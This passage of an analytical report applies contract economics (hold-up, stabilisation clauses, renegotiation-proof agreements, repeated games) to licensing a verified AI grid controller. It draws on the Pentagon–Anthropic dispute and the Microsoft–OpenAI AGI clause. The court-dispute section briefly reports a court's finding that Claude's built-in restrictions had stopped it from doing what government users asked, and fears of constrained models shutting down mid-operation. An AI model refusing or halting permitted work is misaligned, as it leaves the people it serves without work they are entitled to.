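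The threat never to invest again is doubtful, because after a seizure both sides would gain from a fresh start. When Thomas and Worrall allow for this, the lowest discount factor that supports full investment in the example rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. They also assume that the government can't run the plant without the company, which makes seizure less tempting.

Some companies have behaved much as the model predicts. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies split their investments into more stages than engineering required, so they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced its energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages.

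### Stabilisation clauses and investment treaties

Investors have also sought legal protection. In a stabilisation clause, a state promises not to apply later changes in its law to a project, or to compensate the investor for the cost of those changes. In an investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors and usually let them take disputes to international arbitration.

Early observers expected little from investment treaties and arbitration. Thomas and Worrall note that the main centre for arbitrating disputes between investors and states issues binding judgments but can't extract more than the state is willing to pay. Eden reports that by 1998 Vernon thought bilateral treaties promised little and were easy to breach. Both assessments predate most of the arbitration cases that investors have brought, so they are a weak guide to how the system works today.

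The United States tried a harsher remedy in 1962, after Brazil nationalised a telephone company and was slow to agree on compensation. Congress required the President to suspend aid to any government that expropriated American property and did not meet its obligations within six months. The United States applied the rule once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised some oil companies' distribution facilities. Sri Lanka responded by nationalising almost all the remaining facilities, because it had already lost the aid and the penalty no longer deterred it.

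The legal form of a promise may matter more. In Guasch's sample, the parties renegotiated 40 per cent of concessions whose regulatory rules were set only in the contract, 28 per cent of those with rules set by decree and 17 per cent of those with rules set by law. Countries with firmer laws may also have had better institutions, so the law itself may not explain the whole difference. Weak promises raise costs even if nobody breaks them. Guasch estimates that regulatory risk adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital, and that a 5-point increase requires prices to be 20 per cent higher.

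A stabilisation clause in a safety specification could prevent the authority from correcting a mistake. Suppose the authority promises to keep the same storm model for ten years. The developer can then invest without fear of a sudden change, but if the authority learns in year three that severe storms are twice as frequent as it thought, it must keep accepting a controller it knows is too risky. A clause that only promises compensation is safer, because the authority can adopt a new model and pay the developer. Guasch recommends substantial compensation when a government changes a concession on its own. However, an authority with a small budget might still delay a correction because it could not afford the compensation.

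### Which side is immobile when the investment is an AI system?

These studies concern mines, factories and utilities, so applying them to the grid controller is an inference. Like a mine, the data centre and the operator's adapted network can't move. But anyone who holds the model weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model, can copy them, and engineers can take their expertise elsewhere. After deployment, leverage could pass to the developer, the operator or the state, depending on which of these parts the grid can't run without.

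The developer has more bargaining power if the controller needs something only the developer can keep providing, such as a new certificate each time the network changes. It is then in a similar position to Kobrin's manufacturers, whose technology kept changing. The developer must also be able to withdraw the service, which is easiest if the weights stay on its own servers. And the operator must have no good fallback, as was true of the cities that depended on one water company. Fast progress in AI helps the developer only while it stays ahead of its rivals. If several of them can supply an equally good controller, the operator is more like the governments in Guasch's electricity sector, which could find another supplier.

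The operator would gain only if it had its own copy of the weights and could run and verify the controller without help. The developer's spending is then sunk, and the operator can press for a lower fee. Because weights are easy to copy, the developer can't take them back the way an owner can tow away an oil rig. But the operator's advantage lasts only while the old controller is good enough. If a new storm model makes the certificate fail, the operator again needs the developer, or a rival that can do the work.

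The state is in the strongest position if the data centre stands on its territory and the grid can run without the developer's cooperation. This case is closest to Vernon's mine, except that AI chips age within a few years while a copper deposit keeps its value for decades, so a government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, the developer can deter seizure by threatening to withhold future investment, if the state wants more computing capacity and can't easily get it from someone else. If the controller runs from a data centre abroad, the state has no building to seize and can only threaten to suspend the licence, which again requires a working backup.

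An operator that fears the developer will reopen the price could also start small. In the earlier hold-up example, the operator spent 40 on adapting the grid, and the developer gained 20 by reopening the price. Suppose the operator instead adapts four regions one after another, spending 10 on each and paying the developer a fee of 7.5 per region. If the developer reopens the price after the first region, it gains 5 but loses 22.5 in later fees if the operator stops there. After the fourth region, the developer could reopen the price for the whole grid and gain 20 without risking any more fees. Starting small therefore protects the operator only if the developer always expects more business, for instance from upgrades.

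## What happened when limits on deployed AI were reopened?

In two recent disputes, the parties reopened terms on AI systems already in use. The US Defense Department asked the AI company Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its model, Claude. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Both cases are useful evidence on how leverage shifts after signing and on what a party can do to the other side outside the contract. They don't show how parties behave when a verifier decides whether a term has been met, because neither concerns a formally verified specification.

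### The Pentagon's demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the first dispute. The court ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the history below is based on facts that neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic built a version for national security customers, Claude Gov, and went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the department used the model.

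In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract the department signed.

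On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from the department's partners, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

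Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say "I think we are very close here", but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### What each side feared

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

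The government's main argument was that the military answers to the President and the law, and that a supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto over operations. The department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about whether a company may prohibit them in the contract.

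Michael also gave practical reasons. He described Claude as a "black box" that its maker might disable or alter during an operation. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection to it.

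In effect, the government feared hold-up by Anthropic once the military had built its work around Claude. Anthropic replied with evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, change or shut it down. The government did not dispute this evidence in the California case, but argued that a future version might contain hidden changes.

That argument is harder to dismiss. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". A customer that needs each new version depends on the supplier even if the supplier can't alter the old one, much as the grid operator depends on a developer for new certificates. But the department tests every new Claude model and decides when to deploy it, so it could reject a suspicious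 version and keep the old one, though it would then fall behind.

### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If the department had used this outside option and bought from one of them, Anthropic would have lost the department's orders. Anthropic estimated that the penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the July agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average.

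A supplier may refuse a buyer's demand if it would lose only the contract, but accept it if the buyer can also damage its other business. Suppose a contract is worth 10 to a supplier, which counts giving up its safety limits as a loss of 15. Accepting the demand leaves it with −5 and walking away leaves it with 0, so it walks away. If the buyer can also destroy other business worth 40 to the supplier, walking away leaves it with −40, so it does better to give in, even though the buyer has offered nothing extra.

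Anthropic refused anyway. The record doesn't show whether it valued the two limits more than the business at risk, doubted that the government would carry out the threat, or expected a court to stop it.

In practice the two kinds of pressure overlap. A buyer can reasonably refuse any product containing a part it distrusts, including its contractors' products. Government lawyers described one of the designations in roughly this way. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. Hegseth's announcement was far broader, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised its ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

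| Measure | What Anthropic stood to lose | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The department's own orders | Lawful |
| Ban across federal agencies | Civilian government customers | Blocked in California |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Private customers, even for civilian work | Blocked in California |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | A place in national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Struck down in California |
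| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | A place in the department's supply chain, including through contractors | Upheld in Washington |
| Defense Production Act | The right to refuse to supply | Threatened only |

### Two courts, two answers

In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the measures challenged there. Her order left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She read the procurement law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not a company's open insistence on a contract term.

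Lin also distinguished the government's contractual power, which it uses to end a contract, from its sovereign power, which it uses to cut a company off from every agency and from private firms as a public example to others. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, since Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security and Michael had kept negotiating. The government did win on one major point, as Anthropic failed to show that the President's order violated the separation of powers.

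The challenge to the other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during an armed conflict.

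The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also accepted that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the department's decision "a spectacular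 overreach" at the May hearing.

Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws, but they conflict on motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the Washington majority saw a dispute over a contract term. Lin's reading better explains the ban on unrelated business. The majority's reading explains why the department wanted Claude out of its own systems, but it does little to explain why Michael kept trying to sign a deal.

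On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

### What had changed between the parties

Both sides had made investments specific to their relationship. Anthropic had developed special models and gone through vetting. The department and its contractors had built Claude into their systems, and the February orders gave them up to six months to replace it. By then the department's alternatives had improved because rival suppliers had accepted its terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the department at about the time of the ban. The penalties worsened Anthropic's alternatives.

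This resembles the obsolescing bargain in mining, but Anthropic's technology kept changing, and a government that can do without the current model may still want the next one. In April, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and was soon talking with senior White House officials about collaborating. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it.

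Anthropic offered to drop all but two of its restrictions, but the department did not accept those two, and the talks failed without changing them. The dispute also hurt companies that had no part in the talks. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner moved a project for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Outsiders could switch suppliers or submit arguments to the courts, as trade associations, retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google did. After the September ruling, lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

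Applying this to the grid is an inference. Here the state wanted looser limits and the supplier resisted, whereas on the grid one would expect the public authority to defend the blackout bound. But an authority might well want a looser bound during a power shortage. If the developer refused, the authority could threaten the developer's licences in other industries, and the proof would not protect the developer. The developer would be safer if revoking the grid licence were the only action the law let the authority take against it.

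Verification might have eased one part of the Pentagon dispute, the fear of hidden changes to the model. Each new version could have come with a certificate that it had none, if anyone could formally define "no hidden changes" for a model like Claude. Verification would not have settled whether a supplier may prohibit a lawful use.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2025. In return it received rights to use OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit, presented the exception as a way to keep AGI serving its mission instead of its investors.

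The clause posed little risk to Microsoft while AGI seemed remote. Suppose, with invented figures, that the licence is worth 100 to Microsoft and there is a 2 per cent chance that a declaration ends it. The expected loss is 2. If the licence comes to be worth 1,000 and the chance rises to 20 per cent, the same clause carries an expected loss of 200.

As OpenAI grew, Microsoft built data centres for it and put its models into products such as Copilot, so losing access to the models would have been very expensive. The definition of AGI was also open to dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, which is a very different test from outperforming people at most work.

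But Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI wanted to convert its commercial arm into a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's consent. Oracle and others were building data centres for OpenAI, which gave it better alternatives for computing. However, SoftBank, the lead investor in a $40 billion funding round, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025.

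OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, in the restructured OpenAI, and the AGI clause lost much of its force.

| Term | Before | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | An independent expert panel must verify the board's declaration |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Excluded AGI | Run through 2032 and include models made after AGI |
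| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Excluded AGI | Run until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Computing | Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new capacity | No such right, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed, alone or with others |

Unlike the Pentagon dispute, this renegotiation was a trade. OpenAI got its restructuring and more freedom to buy computing elsewhere, and Microsoft got years of secure access. The panel took over part of what economists call a residual control right, because OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone what a vague word meant.

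The companies have since changed their terms again. By July 2026 Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, according to Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026). Amazon had become another major backer of OpenAI, with a completed investment of $50 billion for a stake of about 5 per cent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. In June, Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reported that Microsoft was developing its own advanced models.

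Microsoft and OpenAI probably keep amending their contract instead of ending it partly because each depends on the other. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Corden (2026) describes how concentrated that business is in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. If the relationship broke down, Microsoft could lose that income, and OpenAI would have to replace an enormous amount of computing.

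Outsiders had limited influence. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, and they obtained commitments on safety oversight before letting it proceed. The public, whom the AGI exception was supposed to protect, had no vote when the companies traded away most of that exception. The new rights to later models came with a requirement for safety guardrails, but the companies did not publish the full contract, so outsiders can't judge how strong that requirement is.

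For the grid, the closest parallel is a risk threshold that nobody expects to reach. While the proved risk is 1 in 50,000, the parties may not care who chooses the storm model. At 1 in 10,100, a small revision to the model can end the licence, so whoever controls the revision can ask for large concessions. Microsoft and OpenAI had to negotiate over who would judge a declaration when both already knew what they could lose from one. The grid parties could appoint their judge at the start, before anyone knows whom a new storm model would favour.

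## What makes an agreement renegotiation-proof?

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if there is no situation in which all the parties would prefer to replace its terms. Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause did not meet this condition, and the companies could rewrite it because both preferred the new terms. One party may still come to hate a renegotiation-proof agreement, but it stays in place as long as someone whose consent is needed to change it prefers to keep it.

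Economists define "renegotiation-proof" differently depending on whether a court enforces the agreement. The grid licence is mostly a contract that a court would enforce until the parties changed it. If two countries agreed to limit the AI controllers on their linked grids, no court could enforce the agreement, and each country would comply only for fear of what the other might do if it didn't.

### Contracts that a court enforces

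The freedom to replace a contract with a new one can hurt the parties to it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) illustrates this with a teacher who sets a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied and everyone would rather cancel the test, so pupils who expect it to be cancelled may not study at all.

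A contract is renegotiation-proof if, at every later date, its remaining terms are Pareto efficient given what the parties know by then. The test on Tuesday fails this condition, although it was a sensible plan on Monday. Terms can become wasteful because someone has done something irreversible, like the studying, or because the parties have learned something.

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a buyer that alone knows how much it values a product. Trade gradually reveals this value, and the buyer and seller may be unable to commit not to renegotiate a long-term contract in response. *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (Dewatripont, 1989) finds a similar problem in labour contracts, where a firm's choices under the contract reveal how profitable it is and so make possible changes that both sides prefer.

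### A shutdown that nobody wants

Applying the definition to the grid is an inference, and the figures are invented. Suppose the agreement requires the operator to switch to the backup in severe storms, because the proof does not cover the controller in them. The operator can save 5 units by ignoring the rule. The agreed penalty is to shut the controller down for twenty days, which would cost the operator 20 units. The shutdown would also cost the authority 8, because electricity would become more expensive and households would complain.

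Once the storm has passed without damage, a shutdown can't undo the violation. A waiver saves the operator 20 and the authority 8, so they agree on one. An operator that expects this breaks the rule and keeps its gain of 5, so the penalty doesn't deter it. A forty-day shutdown wouldn't deter it either, because both sides would want to waive it even more.

Now suppose the penalty is a payment of 6 to the authority. The operator would still like a waiver, but the authority would lose 6 by granting one. Breaking the rule would leave the operator with 5 − 6 = −1, so it complies. The payment is much smaller than the cost of the shutdown, but it deters the operator because the authority would rather collect it than waive it.

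The payment has to go to a party with a say in whether to waive it. If it went to a charity, the authority would lose nothing by granting a waiver, and the operator could obtain one with a small concession. The payment also has to be large enough to account for undetected violations. If the authority detects only half of all violations, the payment must exceed 10.

A shutdown is still a real threat when the violation reveals that the controller is dangerous. Suppose the controller behaved during the storm in a way that the world model had ruled out, and that another twenty days of operation would cause expected damage of 12 to the public. The authority then gains 12 − 8 = 4 from the shutdown and will insist on it.

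| Penalty for breaking the storm rule | Effect on operator | Effect on authority | Do both prefer a waiver? | Operator's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, no danger revealed | −20 | −8 | Yes | 5 |
| Shutdown, danger revealed | −20 | +4 | No | −15 |
| Payment of 6 to the authority | −6 | +6 | No | −1 |

So a shutdown clause is weakest against violations that seem harmless afterwards. This is a serious gap when the clause is meant to prevent rare disasters, because even a reckless operator will usually get through a storm without a blackout. The authority would have to judge the risk the operator took, but would be tempted to judge the outcome instead.

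### What the parties can promise

So far the authority has granted waivers for free. If it could sell them, the operator would pay up to 20 to avoid the shutdown. A waiver would save the two parties 28 together, and under the Nash solution each would gain 14. The operator would end up at −20 + 14 = −6 and the authority at −8 + 14 = 6. The operator would therefore pay 6, just as if the agreement had named that payment from the start. The drawback of selling waivers is that the authority would insist on a shutdown only if the expected damage exceeded 28, whereas without payments it insists whenever the expected damage exceeds 8.

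The match between the two payments illustrates the renegotiation-proofness principle, which Neeman and Pavlov (2013) credit to Dewatripont. It holds that the parties can reach any outcome of a renegotiated contract with one they never renegotiate. They work out in advance what they would end up agreeing to in each situation and write those final terms into the contract, so nobody has a reason to reopen it.

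The principle limits what parties can promise. If they can't get a result with terms they would never later agree to change, they can't get it with other terms either, however harsh. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that parties who can write a complete contract never gain from being able to renegotiate, since they could have included any useful change from the start. Being able to renegotiate may well hurt them, by removing threats and sacrifices that were useful only before they had to be carried out.

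That conclusion depends on the contract being complete. If a new climate study surprises the grid parties, a later change may be the only way to correct the specification, so a renegotiation-proof specification is not necessarily good. A bound so loose that every controller passes would also be renegotiation-proof if the developer always refused to tighten it.

A contract between two parties also does little to influence a third if the two can agree to cancel it. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988), a firm promises its workers high severance pay. This makes dismissals so expensive that the firm would maintain its output even if a competitor entered the market, which should deter entry. But once a competitor has entered permanently, the firm and its workers both gain by dropping the severance terms. If everyone has the same information,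 the competitor foresees this and is not deterred. Private information can restore some of the deterrent effect by making it harder for the firm and its workers to agree on new terms.

By the same reasoning, the developer and the operator could not reassure households by promising each other to halve the blackout risk, because they could agree to drop the promise as soon as it became expensive. The promise would be more credible if changing it required the authority's consent.

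### How information undoes a contract

Dewatripont and Maskin describe a case in which the parties learn too much. A firm buys insurance against low profits, but the insurer can observe only how many people the firm employs. To discourage profitable firms from claiming, the contract makes a claimant employ fewer people than would be efficient for two periods. After the first period, the insurer knows that the claimant really does have low profits, and both sides would gain from raising employment to the efficient level. A profitable firm that expects this renegotiation loses less by making a false claim.

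An invented version for the grid shows what is lost. The authority wants to support operators with old networks but can't tell them from operators with modern ones. The controller saves 10 a year on an old network and 30 a year on a modern one. The authority offers 50 to any operator that leaves its controller off for two years. An operator with an old network accepts, because it gives up 20 in savings and so gains 30 overall. An operator with a modern network would give up 60, which is more than the payment, so it doesn't apply.

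A year later the authority knows that every applicant has an old network. A second year without the controller would waste 10, so everyone agrees to end the ban early. If operators with modern networks foresee this, they apply too, because each can collect 50 and give up only 30. With a one-year ban, the authority can pay at most 30 without attracting them, and the operators it wanted to help then gain 20 instead of 30.

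Rigidity can help. If reconnecting a controller took a year, nobody could end the ban early and the original offer would work. Dewatripont and Maskin also show that parties may do better by not setting up a monitoring system, so that they learn less before the contract ends. This conflicts with guaranteed-safe AI, where the parties are supposed to learn as much as possible about the controller. Better information makes violations easier to detect, but it probably also gives the parties more occasions to agree that some costly safeguard is no longer necessary.

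Deadlines have a related weakness, which Dewatripont and Maskin describe for bank loans. Suppose a project needs $1 in each of two years and then returns $1.50. It loses 50 cents overall, so a lender would like to threaten to stop after the first year. But by then the first dollar is spent and the second will bring in $1.50, so the lender pays. The threat is more credible if the lender has no money left for a second loan. On the grid, the authority might give the developer a year to produce a new certificate and then extend the deadline because the work is nearly finished, and a developer that expects extensions has less reason to hurry.

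The parties can deter renegotiation by promising to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate, but only if the outsider can't be bribed. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the outsider would otherwise accept a bribe to let them change the contract, because it receives nothing if they leave the contract alone. In the shutdown example, a waiver is worth 28 to the operator and the authority together. Even if they had promised the outsider 100, they could offer it 5 to give up its claim, and all three would gain. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market might develop for people with a reputation for refusing bribes.

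### Agreements without an enforcer

Suppose two countries with linked grids promise to hold their controllers to the bound of 1 in 10,000. A blackout in one country can spread to the other, but each country saves money by running its own controller less cautiously. The yearly payoffs below come from a prisoner's dilemma in Farrell and Maskin (1989), *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff.

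| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A violates | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single year, each country does better by violating, whatever the other does. If the game repeats indefinitely, they can try to sustain compliance by threatening that both will violate forever after any violation. Neither country could gain by abandoning this punishment alone, so the threat passes subgame perfection, game theory's usual test of credibility. But together they would get 0 a year under the punishment and 2 a year if they both complied, so they would agree to forget the violation. A country that expects this has little reason to fear the punishment.

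Farrell and Maskin's definition deals with this problem. A plan for a repeated game specifies what the players will do after every possible history of violations, so each history has its own continuation. The plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and no continuation is strictly better for every player than another continuation of the same plan. Bernheim and Ray independently reached the same condition in 1989 and called it internal consistency. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), for instance, still uses this condition.

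A threat of permanent violation does not meet the condition, but a short penance does. For one year after a violation, the offender complies while the injured country violates, and then both comply again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total payoffs from the year after the violation onwards are as follows.

| Response to a violation | Offender | Injured country |
|---|---|---|
| Both violate forever | 0 | 0 |
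| One year of penance | 17 | 21 |
| Immediate forgiveness | 20 | 20 |

Both countries prefer forgiveness to permanent violation. The injured country prefers the penance to forgiveness, however, so it won't agree to skip it.

The penance must also deter. Let δ be the discount factor. A country that violates gets 3 this year and −1 next year, when it does penance. If it had complied, it would have received 2 in both years. From the third year on there is no difference, so it complies if

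3 − δ ≤ 2 + 2δ

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. The offender also has to accept its penance. If it complies during the penance it gets −1 and then 2, and if it refuses it gets 0 and has to do the penance a year later. It accepts if −1 + 2δ ≥ 0 − δ, which again requires δ to be at least 1/3.

A threat of permanent violation, if believed, would deter cheating under the same condition, because 3 ≤ 2/(1 − δ) also gives δ ≥ 1/3. Here the countries lose nothing by replacing this non-credible threat with a credible one. Farrell and Maskin regard this as a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma.

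The penance is an unpleasant remedy in a safety agreement, since the injured country spends a year running its grid less safely than it promised. Money would work better, because if both countries comply and the offender pays 3 in compensation, the offender still ends up with −1 for the year and nobody has to take extra risks. Farrell and Maskin's game doesn't include such payments.

In other games the condition rules out much more. Farrell and Maskin's general result is that, when players are patient, an outcome can last if each player can be punished in a way that meets two requirements. The punishment must keep the offender below its usual payoff, even if the offender plays its best response, and must give the other player at least its usual payoff. In *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018) found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly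 more demanding conditions.

In Farrell and Maskin's example of two firms that compete on price, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. A firm that gets very little is hard to punish, because the other firm could hurt it only by cutting its own price and giving up some of its own large profit. Similarly, a safety agreement that gives one party next to nothing could be fragile even if the stronger party is satisfied, because the stronger party would lose too much by enforcing it.

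Two players otherwise have fairly good prospects. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, patient players have an efficient plan that is weakly renegotiation-proof. All these results assume that the game stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful if one party is growing stronger.

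### Why more parties make punishment harder

Environmental treaties show what can happen when many parties have to punish one offender. Scott Barrett studied treaties that no third party can enforce, first in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and then in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), which he revised and published as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999).

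In his model, *N* countries each decide whether to comply. If *z* countries comply in total, a country that violates gets *bz* and a country that complies gets −*c* + *dz*. After a violation, the offender complies for a period while all the others violate. Each punisher then benefits from only one complying country and receives *b*. If the punishers forgive the offender instead, each receives −*c* + *dN*. They carry out the punishment only if *b* is at least as large, so full cooperation requires

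*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*

In one of Barrett's examples, *b* and *d* are 3 and *c* is 4. With two countries, this is the game above, with payoffs of 2, 3, −1 and 0. The limit is 7/3, so three countries are too many.

| Countries | Each punisher's payoff if it punishes | Each punisher's payoff if all forgive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |

Each new member increases the benefit of general compliance, so the punishers give up more by suspending it. Barrett's limit holds even for countries that hardly discount the future.

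The limit can be much higher, but Barrett concludes that treaties among many countries can achieve full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. With *b* and *d* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, and each gains 1. In the game with a limit of two, 150 complying countries would gain 446 each.

He also considers countries that always keep the treaties they sign. The problem is then getting countries to sign. With five countries and the payoffs in the table, two sign and comply for a payoff of 2 each, while the other three stay out and get 6. Good verification would not solve this, because it can show whether a member complies but can't make anyone join.

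Outside penalties can change the result. Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer with deterring free riders by restricting trade between members and non-members, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such deterrent. For linked grids, members might refuse to buy electricity from a country that stays out. This works only if they can replace its electricity cheaply; otherwise they would soon want to resume trade.

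### Punishments that cost less

Later work on climate treaties is less pessimistic. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) shows that an efficient treaty that includes every country can be weakly renegotiation-proof if the countries are patient enough. The apparent contradiction with Barrett comes from different definitions. Barrett requires that none of the punishers would gain from forgiveness, whereas Farrell and Maskin's condition requires only that at least one of them would not.

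The three-country game shows the difference. Suppose that after a violation, one appointed country violates for a year while the offender and the third country comply. The appointed country gets 6, more than the 5 it would get if all complied, so it refuses to forgive. The offender gets 2 instead of 5, which deters it if δ is at least 1/3. The third country also gets only 2, although it has done nothing wrong. It could offer the appointed country 2 units to forgive the offender, and both would be better off. Barrett shows that his limit applies again once the countries meant to punish can pay each other. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definition suits games with more than two players, because smaller groups may make their own deals.

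A gentler punishment may also fail to deter. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) examines this trade-off in games with a known last round, where players contribute to a common pot. If everyone stops contributing after a violation, all the players suffer, as does the environment in the case of climate change. If some players continue, the offender benefits from their contributions, so the final reward for good behaviour must be larger to deter violations. With eight players and a pot that multiplies contributions by four, the offender still gets 3 per round if six others contribute and 1 if only two do.

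Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose to punish an offender without reducing the total effort. Each country has a target, and a country that falls short must do more in the next period while the others do less. Its new duty is

target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

Suppose three countries each have to contribute 10, one falls short by 3, and the agreed factor is 2. The average shortfall is 1, so the offender's next duty is 14 and the others' duties are 8 each. The total remains 30, and the innocent countries gain from the punishment, so they have no reason to waive it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the offender had to make up 1.3 times its shortfall, and nobody else's duty fell. In this example, that rule would raise the total to 33.9. If 30 was the best total, the countries could all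 gain by renegotiating the penalty.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no country or group of countries gains by deviating from this rule. The assumptions suit carbon emissions better than blackouts. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, and countries can trade permits until a further cut costs the same everywhere. Blackout risk is partly local. If one country tightens its bound so that its neighbour can loosen its own, the neighbour's households may end up less safe because of a violation they had no part in.

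### Rival definitions and slow talks

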